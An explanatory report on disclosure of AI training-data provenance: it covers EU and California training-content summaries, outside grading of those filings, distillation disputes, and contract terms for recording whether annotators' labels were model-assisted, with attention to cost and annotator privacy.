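OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. Its two sentences on other sources state that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models on many tasks, and that experienced professionals helped make data that represents real knowledge work. A reader can't tell whether those professionals started from scratch or from a GPT-5.6 draft.

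Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, says that Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data and "may use" internal models. It mentions human preference data, but its entry for other sources refers only to datasets that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets from its workforce. The summary covers more than half a dozen models together, so it doesn't show which Gemini model generated data for which of them.

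The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these filings. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. It gave the GPT-6 Astra filing a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's a C+ and a C, and one from the developer Pleias an A+ for both. The group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes wording such as "may use", which leaves readers unsure whether a company did something, and reports similar ambiguity about synthetic data.

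Blankvoort and colleagues' method grades a summary on how well the company has completed the official form, using 242 checks, 28 of them on synthetic and other data. A company can complete the form perfectly without mentioning assisted labels, so a high grade doesn't mean that the summary explains how models were used in human labeling.

Filings in California are shorter still. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says that human trainers and researchers provide or generate some of the data and that the company also uses synthetic data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Anthropic's filing gives more context for each item, but neither company identifies specific datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) more clearly separates datasets that the company commissioned from those made with "synthetic distilled data",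 although a commissioned dataset can also contain model drafts.

### Whose model wrote the draft?

Buyers also have a commercial reason to find out which model shaped their data. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, as Reuters explains in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

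On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

Annotation can produce the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a vendor's annotators edit drafts from one laboratory's model, and the vendor sells the results to a competitor of that laboratory. If the edits are as light as in the houseplant example, 91% of the words in the delivered answers come from the first laboratory's model.

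It is less clear how far such terms apply when people change the output. A lightly edited draft is close to the original, but an annotator might rewrite every sentence, or only choose between two responses after seeing a rival model's rating. In the last case, the finished label would not show that the annotator had seen the rating unless the rating was also recorded.

Naming the model lets a buyer remove the affected items and keep the rest. The Commission's notice also cites distillation as a reason for disclosure, since companies may want to know whether others have trained on their models. Public filings don't always name the model. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it used "internal and third-party models" for some synthetic data but doesn't name the third parties.

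### Putting the record in the contract

Public filings describe whole collections, so a laboratory that wants records for individual labels has to get them from its vendor. The EU template gives it a legal reason to do so, because Section 2.5 covers synthetic datasets that a vendor creates on the laboratory's behalf. A laboratory that pays for expert answers and unknowingly receives generated ones could publish an incomplete summary. The AI Office enforces these rules and can order corrections. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

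A contract could define unassisted, assisted and generated labels, list the models that the vendor may use, and require the vendor to deliver the record in the same file as the label. It should also specify how to mark missing information. An empty suggestion field could mean that the tool showed no suggestion, or that an export setting removed it. If the laboratory's software reads every blank as "human", it will misclassify assisted labels whose suggestions were removed. Separate entries for "none shown" and "not recorded" prevent this.

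Cost is a smaller obstacle for new data than for old. At 5 kilobytes per record, the records for ten million labels would fill 50 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The first answer is the expensive field because it takes an annotator's time. In the earlier timing example, an item took 35 seconds with a suggestion and 66 seconds when the annotator answered first. Collecting first answers on a random 5% of items would give the company an independent sample and raise the average to only about 36.6 seconds.

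If the tool didn't collect a first answer, it can't be recovered later. The Commission gives providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave out information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, provided they state and justify the gaps.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. The EU template protects details of how laboratories curate data, and it requires them to name private datasets from vendors only if those datasets are already publicly known. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. A private contract avoids public disclosure, but vendors have their own reasons to be reluctant. A customer who pays for an hour of a doctor's writing will probably ask for a lower price if the record shows that a model supplied nine tenths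 of the words.

Detailed records can also compromise annotators' privacy. Timestamps and edits show how quickly someone works and when they pause, and a company could use them for the kind of monitoring that Outlier's contributors have complained about. The text before and after editing, a few timestamps and a code in place of the annotator's name are enough to answer most of the questions above, without keystroke logs or screenshots. The vendor can keep the list that links codes to names, restrict access to it, and delete it once any disputes over pay or quality are settled.

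Undisclosed chatbot use limits what any of these records can prove. Published estimates of such use range from about 1% of submissions to most of the people on one platform. The tool records which suggestions it displayed, but not what the annotator read in another window, so an accurate entry is "no suggestion shown in this tool", a weaker claim than "unassisted".

Some false entries are still detectable because their fields are inconsistent with one another. For example, a record might list a 300-word answer as written from scratch in 40 seconds, which would require typing 450 words a minute. Either the time is wrong or the text came from somewhere else, and the buyer can ask the vendor which.
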